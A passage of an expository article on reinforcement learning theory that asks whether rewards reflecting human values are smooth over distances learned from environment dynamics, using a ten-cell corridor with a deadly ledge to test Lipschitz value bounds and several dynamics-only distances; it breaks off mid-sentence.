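# Are human values smooth over distances built from an environment's dynamics?

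## What does it mean for a reward to be smooth over the dynamics?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that chooses actions, learns from what its actions lead to. Most environments contain far more situations than an agent could try, so it has to apply what it learned in one situation to similar ones. To prove that this works, theorists usually assume some form of smoothness, meaning that the reward, a number for how good a situation is, changes only a little between similar situations. The assumption is still standard. *Improved Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Smooth Kernels* (2026) calls it fundamental to its analysis and treats problems with continuous states as out of reach without some such condition.

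That leaves open what "similar" means. One option is to measure similarity by the environment's dynamics, meaning which situations follow which when the agent acts. Two situations are then close if a few actions lead from one to the other. An agent can learn this distance by watching what happens, without being told what is good or bad. This is attractive for AI safety, where much of the trouble is that people cannot correctly write down what is good or bad. But the distance is only useful for this if the things people care about change gradually along it, and it is far from obvious that they do. The warmth of a room changes gradually, but a walker at the top of a cliff is one step from a fall, so two situations can be close by this measure and still differ greatly in value.

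### Markov decision processes

The standard model of an agent in an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, a reward, and a discount factor. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In backgammon, for example, the positions are the states, the legal moves are the actions, and the probabilities come from the dice.

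The running example is a much smaller MDP. A corridor has ten cells in a row, numbered 1 to 10. At each time step the agent can move one cell left or right, or stay where it is. There is a wall to the left of cell 1 and a ledge to the right of cell 10. If the agent moves right from cell 10, it falls into a state called F, which it can never leave. All transitions are deterministic.

The reward assigns a number to each state. In cell i the reward is i/10 per step, from 0.1 in cell 1 to 1 in cell 10, and in F it is −100 per step forever. Some papers let the reward depend on the action as well. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines it on states alone, and uses it to represent the preferences of the designer, who builds the agent and decides whether to deploy it. "Reward" has that meaning here too, unless it is described as a proxy.

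The discount factor, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. In the corridor it is 0.9, so a reward one step from now counts for 90% of its size, and a reward ten steps from now counts for about 35%.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, such as "move right until cell 10, then stay". The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of all discounted rewards from that state onward:

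V(s) = E[ r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

An agent that stays in cell 10 forever collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which comes to 10. An agent that stays in cell 1 collects a tenth of that. An agent that starts in cell 1 and follows the policy above collects about 6.5, and no policy does better from there. The value of F is −1,000, whatever the agent does. If we change the policy only in cell 10, so that the agent moves right there too, the value of cell 1 drops from 6.5 to about −346, even though the fall is ten steps away and discounting shrinks its effect by almost two thirds.

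### Metrics, quasimetrics and the step distance

A metric is a distance in the everyday sense. It is never negative, it is zero only between a point and itself, and it is the same in both directions. It also obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going through a third point is never shorter than going directly. The straight-line distance between towns on a map is a metric.

Distances built from actions are rarely symmetric. A distance that may differ between the two directions but still satisfies the triangle inequality is called a quasimetric, the term Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use for distances between states in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*. *On Extended Versions of Dancs-Hegedüs-Medvegyev's Fixed Point Theorem* (2015) gives the example of walking times between mountain villages, where going up takes longer than going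 down. Quasimetrics are the normal case in MDPs, since the cost of the best plan for getting from one state to another is a quasimetric, as *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings* (2022) points out.

The simplest distance of this kind is the step distance. The step distance from s to t is the smallest number of actions that can take the agent from s to t, and it is infinite if the agent can't get there. In the corridor, cells 3 and 7 are four steps apart in either direction. The step distance is 1 from cell 10 to F but infinite from F to cell 10.

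*Learning the Minimum Action Distance* (Steccanella, Evans and colleagues, 2025) calls the step distance the "minimum action distance" and trains neural networks to estimate it from recorded sequences of states. The recordings need not include rewards or actions. If a recording contains state t seven steps after state s, the distance from s to t is at most seven. Enough of these upper limits, combined with the triangle inequality, give fairly accurate estimates of the distances. The step distance is one of several dynamics-only distances, which measure how far apart two states are using transitions and actions but no reward.

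### Why leave the reward out of the distance?

The distance leaves out the designer's reward, even though the reward is what matters, because it is usually not available in a form that anyone should build on. In Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy's model, the designer could write down a full specification of their own preferences given enough time. Given almost no time, the designer does not know which specification is right. Marklund and colleagues call this specification uncertainty, and it remains even if the designer understands the environment perfectly.

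In practice the agent gets a proxy reward, for example one from a neural network fitted to people's choices between outcomes. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, start from the premise that a proxy is needed because human preferences are too complex to codify. Any distance that uses the proxy inherits its mistakes. Suppose the designer of the corridor agent never thought of the ledge and rewarded the agent for how far to the right it was. F then gets about the same reward as cell 10, so a distance that compares rewards puts them close together. The transitions haven't changed, and anyone who examines them can still find that nothing leads out of F. The step distance also puts F close to cell 10, because they are one step apart, but that comes from the corridor itself and not from a mistake in specifying the reward.

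A correct reward can also become useless if the agent stops describing the world in the terms the reward uses. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, with temperature defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then replaces its classical physics with quantum physics, and its new model may not contain atoms. De Blanc proposes matching the states of the old model with those of the new one by their dynamics, so that corresponding states should respond to actions in corresponding ways and produce similar sensor readings.

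De Blanc tried his method on a small example. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four places, wants to stand at the right-hand end, and then learns that there are five places. The best match from ten runs of a simple search paired the right-hand end of the old corridor with the right-hand end of the new one, so the agent's goal was preserved. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, but the example makes it plausible that dynamics can still identify states after the vocabulary for describing them changes. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) gives a cleaner result in support of this idea. It describes each state by its temporal distances from all other states, and this description stays the same however the environment encodes its states.

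The bisimulation metric, the best-known distance between the states of an MDP, does not meet this need because it depends on the reward. *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes* (Ferns, Panangaden and Precup, 2012) builds it by setting every distance to zero and repeating an update until it reaches the least fixed point. Each update adds the difference between two states' immediate rewards to the distance between the states that follow, so if the reward is constant, all distances stay at zero. More generally, the largest bisimulation distance under a policy is at most a fixed multiple of the largest difference in reward, a bound that *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites from *Towards Robust Bisimulation Metric Learning* (Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong, 2021). An agent without a usable reward therefore needs another source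 of distance.

### The assumption

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest change in the function per unit of distance. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) defines it as the supremum, over all pairs of points, of the change in the function divided by the distance between the points, and calls the function Lipschitz if this number is finite. For example, if the steepest stretch of a road climbs 10 cm per metre, the Lipschitz constant of the road's altitude is 0.1, and two points 200 metres apart along the road differ in altitude by at most 20 metres.

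Applied to rewards, the assumption is that the reward changes by at most L for each unit of distance between two states. For every pair of states s and t,

|r(s) − r(t)| ≤ L · d(s, t).

If L is small and the dynamics do not drive nearby states apart too fast, an agent can lose only a limited amount of value by acting in one state as if it were another.

A reward is smooth over the step distance exactly when no single transition can change it much. If no transition changes the reward by more than L, then a shortest path of n steps from s to t changes it by at most n · L, which is L · d(s, t).

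Under this inequality, a reward r is smooth only relative to a distance d. *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning* (Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro, 2021) illustrates this with two extreme distances. The first puts any two different states at distance 1. Every bounded reward is then Lipschitz, with L equal to the gap between the highest and lowest rewards. This distance is useless for generalization because no state is near any other. The second puts all states at distance 0, so only constant rewards are Lipschitz.

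The assumption is also easy to satisfy trivially. If the distance between two states is defined as the difference between their rewards, the inequality holds with L = 1 for any reward. But computing this distance requires the reward, which the agent lacks. The assumption has content only if the distance is defined first, without using the reward, and the theoretical papers do proceed in that order. *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) first assumes that the learner is given a metric, then separately assumes that rewards and transitions are Lipschitz in that metric. *Provably Adaptive Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Metric Spaces* (2024) also starts from a space with a metric.

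Outside such theorems, a reward can be described as smooth without specifying the distance. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues draw the designer's reward as a curve over all possible outcomes, mostly near zero with some tall spikes up and down. The caption describes the horizontal axis as having "nearby outcomes producing similar rewards" but doesn't define "nearby". The definition hardly matters for a sketch, but a guarantee would depend on it.

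If we leave out F for now, each step in the corridor changes the reward by 0.1, so L = 0.1 in the step distance. Cells 2 and 9 are seven steps apart, so their rewards differ by 0.7. If even cells instead had reward 1 and odd cells had reward 0, L would be 1 in the same distance.

Under the original reward, putting F back in raises L from 0.1 to 101, because F is one step from cell 10 and the reward falls from 1 to −100 on that step. The distance from F back to cell 10 is infinite, but this doesn't lower L, because the inequality has to hold for both orders of the pair and the shorter distance sets the stricter limit. The transition from cell 10 to F causes the whole increase, since every other transition in the corridor still changes the reward by 0.1 or not at all.

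The reward is still Lipschitz, since its constant of 101 is finite. With finitely many states, any reward is Lipschitz in the step distance, because two different states are at least one step apart. A finite constant is therefore too weak a test, and "smooth reward" here means one whose Lipschitz constant, in the chosen distance, is small enough to give a useful bound. A constant of 101 guarantees that the rewards of cells 3 and 4 differ by at most 101, but they actually differ by 0.1.

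## How does a smooth reward limit the loss of value?

The Lipschitz constant of the reward limits how much the reward can differ between two states at a single moment. But decisions depend on value, which also includes later rewards, and two states with similar rewards can lead to very different states. A bound on value therefore needs a second number, which measures how fast the dynamics can separate two nearby states.

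### The Wasserstein distance and the expansion factor

With deterministic transitions, this is easy to measure by taking the same action in both states and comparing the distance between the next states with the distance between the original ones. With random transitions, each action leads to a probability distribution over next states, so the comparison needs a distance between distributions.

The usual choice is the Wasserstein distance. Imagine one distribution as a heap of sand and the other as a heap of the same weight but a different shape. Moving sand from x to y costs its weight times d(x, y), and the Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest way to turn the first heap into the second. In symbols,

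W(μ, ν) = the smallest possible E[ d(X, Y) ], where X follows the distribution μ and Y follows ν.

The freedom lies in how X and Y depend on each other, and a particular choice of this dependence is a "coupling".

Asadi and colleagues show why two better-known measures are unsuitable. In their example, the environment randomly shifts the state up or down by c₁, and an imperfect model shifts it by c₂. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two outcomes is infinite unless c₁ and c₂ are equal. The total variation distance is 1 whenever the outcomes don't overlap, however close they are. The Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|.

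The expansion factor L_P is the most by which one step of the dynamics can multiply the distance between two states. It is the smallest number such that, for every action a and every pair of states s and t,

W( P(·|s, a), P(·|t, a) ) ≤ L_P · d(s, t),

where P(·|s, a) is the distribution of the next state after action a in s. In the corridor, the action "stay" has an expansion factor of 1, since nothing moves. Asadi and colleagues give a gridworld with obstacles in which the factor is 2. Take two cells side by side, with an obstacle above one of them. The action "up" moves the agent in the free cell and leaves the agent in the other where it is, so two positions that were one step apart are now two steps apart.

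### The bound and its proof

Write V*(s) for the value of s under the best policy and L_r for the Lipschitz constant of the reward. If γL_P is below 1, then for every pair of states

|V*(s) − V*(t)| ≤ L_r / (1 − γL_P) · d(s, t).

We can compare two copies of the agent that take the same actions, one starting from s and the other from t. After k steps, the copies are on average at most L_P^k · d(s, t) apart. Their expected rewards then differ by at most L_r times that distance, and discounting multiplies the difference by γ^k. Summing these bounds over all k gives a geometric series, which is finite because γL_P < 1.

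The proof makes this precise with value iteration, a procedure that computes the best achievable value over longer and longer horizons. It starts with V₀ = 0 everywhere and repeats

V_{n+1}(s) = r(s) + γ · max_a E[ V_n(s′) ],

where s′ is the next state after action a. *A Bayesian Composite Risk Approach for Stochastic Optimal Control* (2024) contains a short version of the argument, which tracks the Lipschitz constant of V_n from one round to the next. Call this constant L_n.

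Let X and Y be the next states after taking the same action in s and t, coupled to minimize the average of d(X, Y). This minimum average is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is at most L_P · d(s, t). Since V_n(X) and V_n(Y) differ by at most L_n · d(X, Y), the expected next values differ by at most L_n · L_P · d(s, t).

This holds for every action. If no action's expected value changes by more than some amount between s and t, the largest of these values can't change by more than that either, so taking the maximum does no harm. Discounting multiplies the difference by γ, and the immediate rewards add at most L_r · d(s, t). Together,

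L_{n+1} ≤ L_r + γL_P · L_n.

Since V₀ is constant, L₀ = 0, and repeated substitution gives

L_n ≤ L_r · (1 + γL_P + (γL_P)² + … + (γL_P)^(n−1)) ≤ L_r / (1 − γL_P).

Every V_n satisfies this limit, and V_n converges to V*, so V* satisfies it too. The literature usually states the result for metrics, but the argument doesn't require the distance to be the same in both directions, so the result also holds for the step distance.

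### How strict is the condition on the dynamics?

The condition γL_P < 1 becomes harder to meet the more an agent cares about the future. With γ = 0.9, the expansion factor L_P must stay below about 1.11, and with γ = 0.99, below about 1.01. In *DeepMDP*, Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019) call this condition "relatively strong" and explain that it rules out close states whose futures diverge. They add that it is unnecessary if episodes end after a finite time.

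*Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* assumes episodes of fixed length and no discounting. The value is then always Lipschitz, but its constant can grow quickly with episode length because it sums the powers of the expansion factor. If the factor is 2, the constant is 1,023 times L_r for an episode of 10 steps and over a million times L_r for one of 20. The paper's algorithm also must be given the constant in advance. A workaround avoids this, but it adds a term that grows exponentially with the constant to the bound on the agent's total loss.

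The condition is stricter still under the step distance. Step distances in a deterministic environment are whole numbers, so if an action moves two states that are one step apart further from each other, they end up at least two steps apart and L_P is at least 2. For any γ of 0.5 or more, the condition therefore holds only if no action moves neighbouring states further apart, and the obstacle in the gridworld is enough to violate it. The condition can at least be checked from transitions alone, without any reward.

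### Using one state's best action in another

The bound on V* does not yet say what happens if an agent mistakes one state for another. For that we need the value of particular actions. Let Q*(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, so that Q*(s, a) = r(s) + γ · E[ V*(s′) ]. By the same reasoning as in the proof, its Lipschitz constant L_Q is at most

L_r + γL_P · L_r / (1 − γL_P) = L_r / (1 − γL_P),

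the same number as for V*.

Now suppose that a is the best action in s, b is the best action in t, and the agent is in t but takes a. Its value loss is Q*(t, b) − Q*(t, a). Moving from t to s changes each of these two terms by at most L_Q · d(s, t), and in s the action b is no better than a. Hence

Q*(t, b) − Q*(t, a) ≤ Q*(s, b) − Q*(s, a) + 2 · L_Q · d(s, t) ≤ 2 · L_Q · d(s, t).

This inequality is the mathematical basis for local generalization, the assumption that an action known to be right in one state is nearly right in similar states. It bounds the loss when an agent borrows one action from a similar state and acts optimally afterwards. An agent that borrows an action at every step can lose this much each time, which multiplies the bound by 1/(1 − γ), or by 100 if γ = 0.99.

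### The bound in the corridor

Gelada and colleagues also prove the bound for a fixed policy, with L_r and L_P measured under that policy. The simplest policy in the corridor is "stay", under which L_P = 1. Without F, an agent that stays in cell i collects i/10 per step, so V(i) = i. The bound is 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 1 per step of distance, which is exactly the difference in value between neighbouring cells.

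With F included, L_r is 101 and the bound becomes 101 / (1 − 0.9) = 1,010 per step. This is exact for one pair, because V(10) = 10 and V(F) = −1,000, but the same constant applies everywhere. For cells 3 and 4, whose values still differ by 1, the bound has grown from 1 to 1,010. It is now uninformative, because all values in the corridor lie between −1,000 and 10, so no two can differ by more than 1,010.

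The value loss also depends on the ledge. If a second wall replaces the ledge, two agents that take the same action never move further apart. L_Q is then at most 1, so an agent that takes the best action for a neighbouring cell loses at most 2. The actual loss is smaller. An agent in cell 9 that stays put, which is the best action in cell 10, loses 0.09. With the ledge in place, an agent in cell 10 that moves right, which is the best action in cell 9, loses 909.

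The ledge also violates the condition on the dynamics once the agent can move. Cell 10 is one step from F. The action "move left" takes an agent in cell 10 to cell 9, which is two steps from F, but leaves an agent in F where it is. The action doubles the distance between the two states, so L_P is at least 2 and γL_P is at least 1.8. The theorem therefore gives no bound on V* for the full corridor.

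### Which kinds of continuity imply which

Le Lan and colleagues study more generally when the continuity of one function of an MDP implies the continuity of another. They consider four kinds of continuity, from continuity at each point to the strongest, a single Lipschitz constant for the whole space. For each kind, continuous rewards and transitions imply a continuous Q*, and a continuous Q* implies a continuous V*. For the strongest kind, the first implication also requires γL_P < 1.

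The implications don't hold in reverse, so a smooth V* does not ensure the smooth Q* that the guarantee on value loss needs. In their counterexample for V* and Q*, one action is worth 1 in every state, while the value of a second action jumps from 0 to 0.5 at some point. The second action is never the best one, so V* is 1 everywhere. Similarly, in the corridor with the ledge, V* differs by at most about 0.6 between neighbouring cells among the ten, but moving right is worth 9.9 in cell 9 and −899 in cell 10. This matters for safety because a good policy never takes the dangerous action, so an observer who sees only how well such a policy does in each cell would conclude that neighbouring cells are interchangeable.

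Q* can be continuous even when the reward is not. If the reward rises by 0.5 at some point and the next state's value falls by 0.5/γ at the same point, the two jumps cancel in Q*. Le Lan and colleagues also offer an example meant to show this, in which one action always has reward 1 and the other action's reward jumps. Their example doesn't quite work, because the second action's Q* jumps with its reward and only V* is constant.

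A value can also be smooth when the dynamics are not. *Anytime Guarantees for Reachability in Uncountable Markov Decision Processes* (2020) describes an agent on the line from 0 to 1 that picks a number at each step. The agent jumps to 1 if its position is below the number, jumps to 0 if its position is above it, and stays where it is if the two are equal. A tiny change in position can therefore send the agent to the opposite end. But an agent that wants to reach 1 can always pick the number 1, so every position has the same value. A large expansion factor therefore removes the guarantee, but the value may still be smooth.

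A fixed policy adds a complication because it may choose different actions in s and t. Le Lan and colleagues illustrate this with two actions worth s and s + 1 in state s. Both values change smoothly with s, but the value of a policy that switches from the first action to the second at s = 0 jumps by 1 there. Their theorem therefore also requires the policy to be continuous, and for the Lipschitz case it requires γL_P(1 + L_π) < 1, where L_π is the Lipschitz constant of the policy. They point out that continuity is restrictive. If the states form a connected space, such as the positions of a car on a road, and there are finitely many actions, the only continuous deterministic policies take the same action everywhere, which excludes a policy that starts braking at some point before a junction.

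Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, use a finer version of the condition. They train simulators whose errors a policy cannot exploit, and they need the Lipschitz constant of the value to convert errors in the simulated next states into errors in value. Their condition is

γ(L_P^s + L_π · L_P^a) < 1,

where L_P^s measures how far the next state moves when the state changes, and L_P^a how far it moves when the action changes. The second term is the price of a policy that reacts to its surroundings.

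Both conditions can fail even when a policy never moves two states farther apart. One example is the policy "move right until cell 10, then stay" in the corridor with two walls. If any two different actions count as a distance of 1 apart, then L_π = 1, because the action changes between cells 9 and 10. The condition of Le Lan and colleagues gives 0.9 · 2 = 1.8. That of Dann and colleagues gives 0.9 · 3 = 2.7, since moving left instead of right changes the next cell by up to two. Gelada and colleagues measure the expansion under the policy directly, which again gives the bound of 1 per step.

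### When the dynamics spread states apart

In continuous environments γL_P often exceeds 1 for a more serious reason than a wall or a switch of action, because small differences grow again and again. The value can then lose its Lipschitz constant altogether, even if the reward is smooth. It usually keeps a weaker property, Hölder continuity, which means that

|V(s) − V(t)| ≤ C · d(s, t)^α

for some constant C and some exponent α between 0 and 1. An exponent of 1 is the Lipschitz case. With an exponent of 0.5, cutting the bound by a factor of 10 takes states that are 100 times closer.

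*Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) shows that the value function is Hölder continuous for some exponent if the rewards, transitions and policy are Lipschitz and the state and action spaces have finite size. *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning* (2024) gives the exponent in terms of the expansion factor L_P, for both random and deterministic transitions. If L_P is below 1/γ, the value function is Lipschitz. If L_P equals 1/γ, any exponent below 1 works, but the Hölder constant C grows without limit as the exponent approaches 1. If L_P is above 1/γ, the exponent is ln(1/γ) / ln L_P.

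This formula comes from how quickly nearby states separate. If two states start a small distance δ apart and that distance grows by a factor of L_P per step, they are a full unit apart after about ln(1/δ) / ln L_P steps. After that, their rewards may be unrelated, but the total reward from then on is discounted by γ raised to that number of steps, which equals δ raised to the power ln(1/γ) / ln L_P.

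*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) proves a version for deterministic systems that replaces the worst single step with a long-run rate. This rate is the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ, a standard measure of chaos. A tiny separation between states grows by a factor of roughly e^(λt) after t steps. λ is a fairer measure than L_P because a pair of states that moves apart once, at an obstacle, does not raise λ. The value is Lipschitz if λ is below −log γ, and Hölder continuous with exponent −log(γ)/λ if λ is above it.

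With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.1, the exponent is about 0.1. Making two states a million times closer therefore only reduces the bound on their difference in value to about a quarter, since 0.000001^0.1 ≈ 0.25. To reduce it to a hundredth, the states would have to be within about 10⁻²⁰ of each other, which is far closer than any sensor could distinguish.

A better proof would not remove the exponent. Wang and colleagues give an example on the line from −1 to 1, where each step multiplies the agent's position by a number θ greater than 1 until the agent reaches the end of the line. The penalty at each step is the distance from 0, which is smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of 1. An agent that starts at 0 stays there and receives no penalty. With γ = 0.99 and θ about 1.105, which corresponds to λ = 0.1, an agent that starts one millionth away accumulates a discounted penalty of at least 24, out of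 a possible 100. A smooth reward therefore does not guarantee a smooth value, even if the dynamics contain no jumps.

The roughness of the value also depends on the reward. A constant reward gives a constant value even in a chaotic system, and Wang and colleagues note that their exponent is tight only if the cost continues to differ between trajectories as they separate. In experiments on simulated robots with randomly initialised neural-network policies, they varied the policy's parameters instead of the starting state, a case for which they prove the same exponent. For an inverted pendulum, which is not chaotic, the total cost appeared Lipschitz. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link pendulum, they estimated an exponent of 0.43 at γ = 0.9. For a hopping robot, the cost was almost a straight line over a small interval at γ = 0.8 and looked completely jagged at γ = 0.99.

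Agents can still learn in these conditions. *Improving Value Estimation Critically Enhances Vanilla Policy Gradient* (Wang, Zhang and Gao, 2025) describes the Lyapunov exponent as typically positive in many continuous-control environments. Yet it reports that a basic learning algorithm matched or outperformed PPO, a popular and more elaborate one, on the standard benchmarks once the basic algorithm updated its value estimates more often. However, such environments don't guarantee that a state close to a familiar one has a similar value.

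A designer can restore the guarantee by discounting more heavily. For λ = 0.1, the value is Lipschitz again once γ is below about 0.905. But at γ = 0.9, a disaster 100 steps away counts for less than 0.003% of its size, so the value function is smooth largely because it leaves out distant harm.

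## Which distances can be built from dynamics alone, and what do they call near?

A smooth reward limits the value loss only between states that are close, and the dynamics alone do not determine which states are close. Two states may count as close because a policy leads them into similar futures, because the agent can get quickly from one to the other, or because its actions work in the same way in both. Each idea gives a family of distances, and even in the corridor, the three families differ on which states are close.

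### Similar futures

The successor representation describes a state by what happens afterwards. For a fixed policy π, it counts how often the agent can expect to visit each state x if it starts in s, with later visits discounted:

M^π(s, x) = E[ 1{s₀ = x} + γ · 1{s₁ = x} + γ² · 1{s₂ = x} + … ], with s₀ = s,

where 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The counts for one starting state form a row, and a simple distance between s and t is the sum of the differences between their rows, entry by entry. Every row adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 in the corridor, so the largest possible distance there is 20. It means that the two futures have no state in common.

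An agent can learn the rows from recorded transitions without any reward, because the row of s is one visit to s plus γ times the average row of the next state. The agent starts with a guess and keeps correcting each row towards this sum. Once a reward is available, it gets the value of π by multiplying each count by the reward of that state and adding the products. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023) use this separation of dynamics from reward in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* to train agents that can take on a new task without further learning.

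The same formula gives a guarantee that needs no smoothness at all. Since all rows have the same sum,

|V^π(s) − V^π(t)| ≤ ½ · (highest reward − lowest reward) · d(s, t).

The value of π is therefore Lipschitz in this distance for any reward function. But the Lipschitz constant is half the range of the reward, which is 50.5 in the corridor, and the guarantee holds only for the policy π.

The distance also depends on π. Under the careful policy "move right until cell 10, then stay", the row of cell 10 contains ten discounted visits to cell 10 and nothing else. The row of cell 9 contains one visit to cell 9 and nine to cell 10, so the two cells are 2 apart. The same calculation gives 2 for every pair of neighbouring cells, so cell 10 does not stand out. F is 20 away from every cell, which makes cell 10 no nearer to F than cell 1 is.

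If the agent instead always moves right, the row of cell 10 becomes one visit to cell 10 and nine to F, and the distance from cell 10 to F drops from 20 to 2, even though the corridor is the same. The Lipschitz constant of the reward is about 5 under the first policy and about 50 under the second.

Under this family of distances, a smooth reward must give similar values to states with similar futures, which is a problem for temporary harm. If a second of agony and a second of comfort lead to the same next state, they are only 2 apart, however much people care about the difference.

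In large environments the rows are too long to store, so Touati and colleagues approximate them with a limited number of learned features, for a whole family of policies at once. On 13 simulated tasks, and with good recordings, their best method reached 85% of the performance of agents trained with the reward. The resulting policies are exactly optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the features. A reward with a narrow spike, such as the one at F, is probably hard to build from a few features.

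### Time to get there

The step distance does not depend on a policy because it measures the fastest route any policy could take. More generally, each transition can have its own cost, and the lowest total cost of getting from s to g is the quasimetric distance between them. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) proves the converse, that every quasimetric is the optimal cost in some MDP. A neural network that can represent only quasimetrics therefore excludes no possible optimal cost. For a fixed policy, the cost may violate the triangle inequality. A poor policy might get quickly to a halfway point, and quickly from there to the goal, but take longer than those two trips combined when heading straight for the goal.

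Their learning method, quasimetric reinforcement learning, makes the average distance between states as large as possible without letting any recorded transition be longer than its cost. In the corridor, each transition has a cost of 1. Four transitions separate cells 3 and 7, so the distance between them can grow to 4 but no further. A single transition connects cell 10 and F, so they end up 1 apart. The proof requires deterministic transitions and recordings that cover the environment.

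Steccanella and colleagues also use longer stretches of the recordings. Their method, MadDist, treats the number of steps between two states in a recording as both a target and an upper limit for the distance between them, and pushes randomly chosen pairs apart. To test the distances, they used a deliberately weak planner that tries random sequences of actions in a simulator. With MadDist, the planner reached every goal on four of six rolling-ball maze datasets and at least 93% of goals on the other two. For a four-legged robot whose recordings contained only random movement, it reached 80% of goals, compared with 49% with quasimetric reinforcement learning.

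Another of their test environments contains a cliff, and an agent that falls off it lands back at the start. The agent is supposed to avoid the fall, but under the step distance the fall counts as a shortcut because it is the quickest way back. The step distance is correct as a measure of time, but a short distance doesn't mean the agent should take that route.

#### When transitions are random

The step distance depends only on which transitions are possible. Suppose a railing closes off the ledge in the corridor, and an agent that moves right in cell 10 stays where it is unless the railing gives way, which happens once in a million tries. The step distance from cell 10 to F is still 1, but the expected time to F is a million steps. Expected time has its own defect, because it is infinite whenever there is any chance of never arriving.

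The successor distance lies in between. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, define it from the discounted probability p^π(g | s) of being in g at a random later time:

d(s, g) = min over π of ln( p^π(g | g) / p^π(g | s) ).

Dividing by the probability for an agent that is already in g cancels whatever happens after arrival. The distance is then −ln E[γ^T] for the policy that makes it smallest, where T is the number of steps until the agent first reaches g. If the agent is sure to arrive after n steps, this equals n · ln(1/γ), which is the step distance in different units. Behind the railing, F is as far from cell 10 as a state the agent is sure to reach in about 110 steps.

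The choice of distance greatly affects what counts as smooth. If the reward may change by up to 0.1 per unit of distance, then the rewards of cell 10 and F may differ by up to 0.1 under the step distance, 11 under the successor distance, and 100,000 under expected time.

The successor distance satisfies the triangle inequality even when transitions are random. An agent can always go to some state w first and then continue to g, so the largest achievable E[γ^T] for the whole trip is at least the product of the largest values for the two legs. The negative logarithm turns this product into a sum. Myers, Zheng and colleagues point out that earlier temporal distances failed to satisfy the triangle inequality in random environments.

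They learn the distance with contrastive learning, which trains a network to tell states that followed s in a recording from states that did not. The network's ideal score for s and g is ln( p(g | s) / p(g) ). Subtracting this from the score of g with itself cancels p(g) and leaves the successor distance for the policy that made the recordings, so the distance again depends on a policy. If the recordings come from a careful agent, nothing in them connects cell 10 with F.

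Temporal metric distillation, which Myers and colleagues published in 2025, is meant to remove this dependence. It starts from the contrastive estimate and adds two constraints to the triangle inequality. The first sets the distance from a state to any action in that state to zero, because choosing an action takes no time. The second makes the distance after an action agree with the distances from the states that follow. The estimate then converges to the optimal successor distance if the recordings cover all states and actions, which in the corridor includes stepping off the ledge.

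The method did well in some environments with random dynamics. When a four-legged robot navigated a maze with random teleports, the method reached 50% of goals, compared with 32% for the next-best method and 2% for quasimetric reinforcement learning. In a similar maze with a rolling ball, it reached 29%, but a value-learning method without a quasimetric reached 44%.

Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, compare each state with a randomly chosen later point of the recording instead of only the next state, so that information travels further in one update. This weakens the guarantee to a policy at least as good as the recorded behaviour. On 95 simulated tasks, the average success rate was 36%, about twice that of the next best method. In an especially large maze, with only short recordings to learn from,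 it was 28%, and no other method exceeded 0.5%. A real robot arm trained this way put one object in its place in 12 of 15 trials and four objects in a row in 2 of 15, while none of the three comparison methods ever placed four.

The latest methods use more knowledge of how an agent can move. The spot beside a parked car is close on a map, but the car can reach it only by combining turns with driving forwards and backwards. Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026), in *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry From Finite-Time Reachability*, estimate which movements an agent can combine over several steps and limit how fast the distance may change along them. In a large maze with a humanoid robot and short recordings, their method reached 89% of goals, compared with 3% for quasimetric reinforcement learning. The robot touched a wall in 6% of time steps instead of 18%, although no reward penalized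 contact. Walls affect the recorded transitions because they stop the robot. But the method also infers walls from places that the recordings never enter, so a place that earlier agents avoided for good reason could look like a wall too.

All these experiments test whether a distance helps an agent reach a goal. They are good evidence that agents can learn temporal distances without rewards, at least in simulated mazes, but they don't test whether anything people value changes slowly along the way.

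### What the agent's actions influence

The third family is designed to ignore parts of a camera image that have nothing to do with the agent, such as moving clouds, which a learned temporal distance can use model capacity to represent. It uses an inverse-dynamics model, which predicts the action taken between two consecutive states from a few features of each state. Training selects features that help predict the action, so they leave out the clouds. The distance between two states is the difference between their features.

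Such features can drop too much. In the corridor, suppose cell 1 and F each have their own label, and cells 2 to 10 are labelled B, C, A, B, C, A, B, C, A. A change from A to B is then always a move to the right, a change from A to C is always a move to the left, and every other change of label also fixes the direction. The labels therefore identify the action exactly as well as the cell numbers do. But cells 4, 7 and 10 all have the label A, so the distance between them is zero, even though moving right is harmless in cells 4 and 7 and disastrous in cell 10.

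Rudolph, Chuck and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance*, call one-step features myopic and extend them over time. Their distance has the form of the bisimulation metric, with the features ψ in place of the reward:

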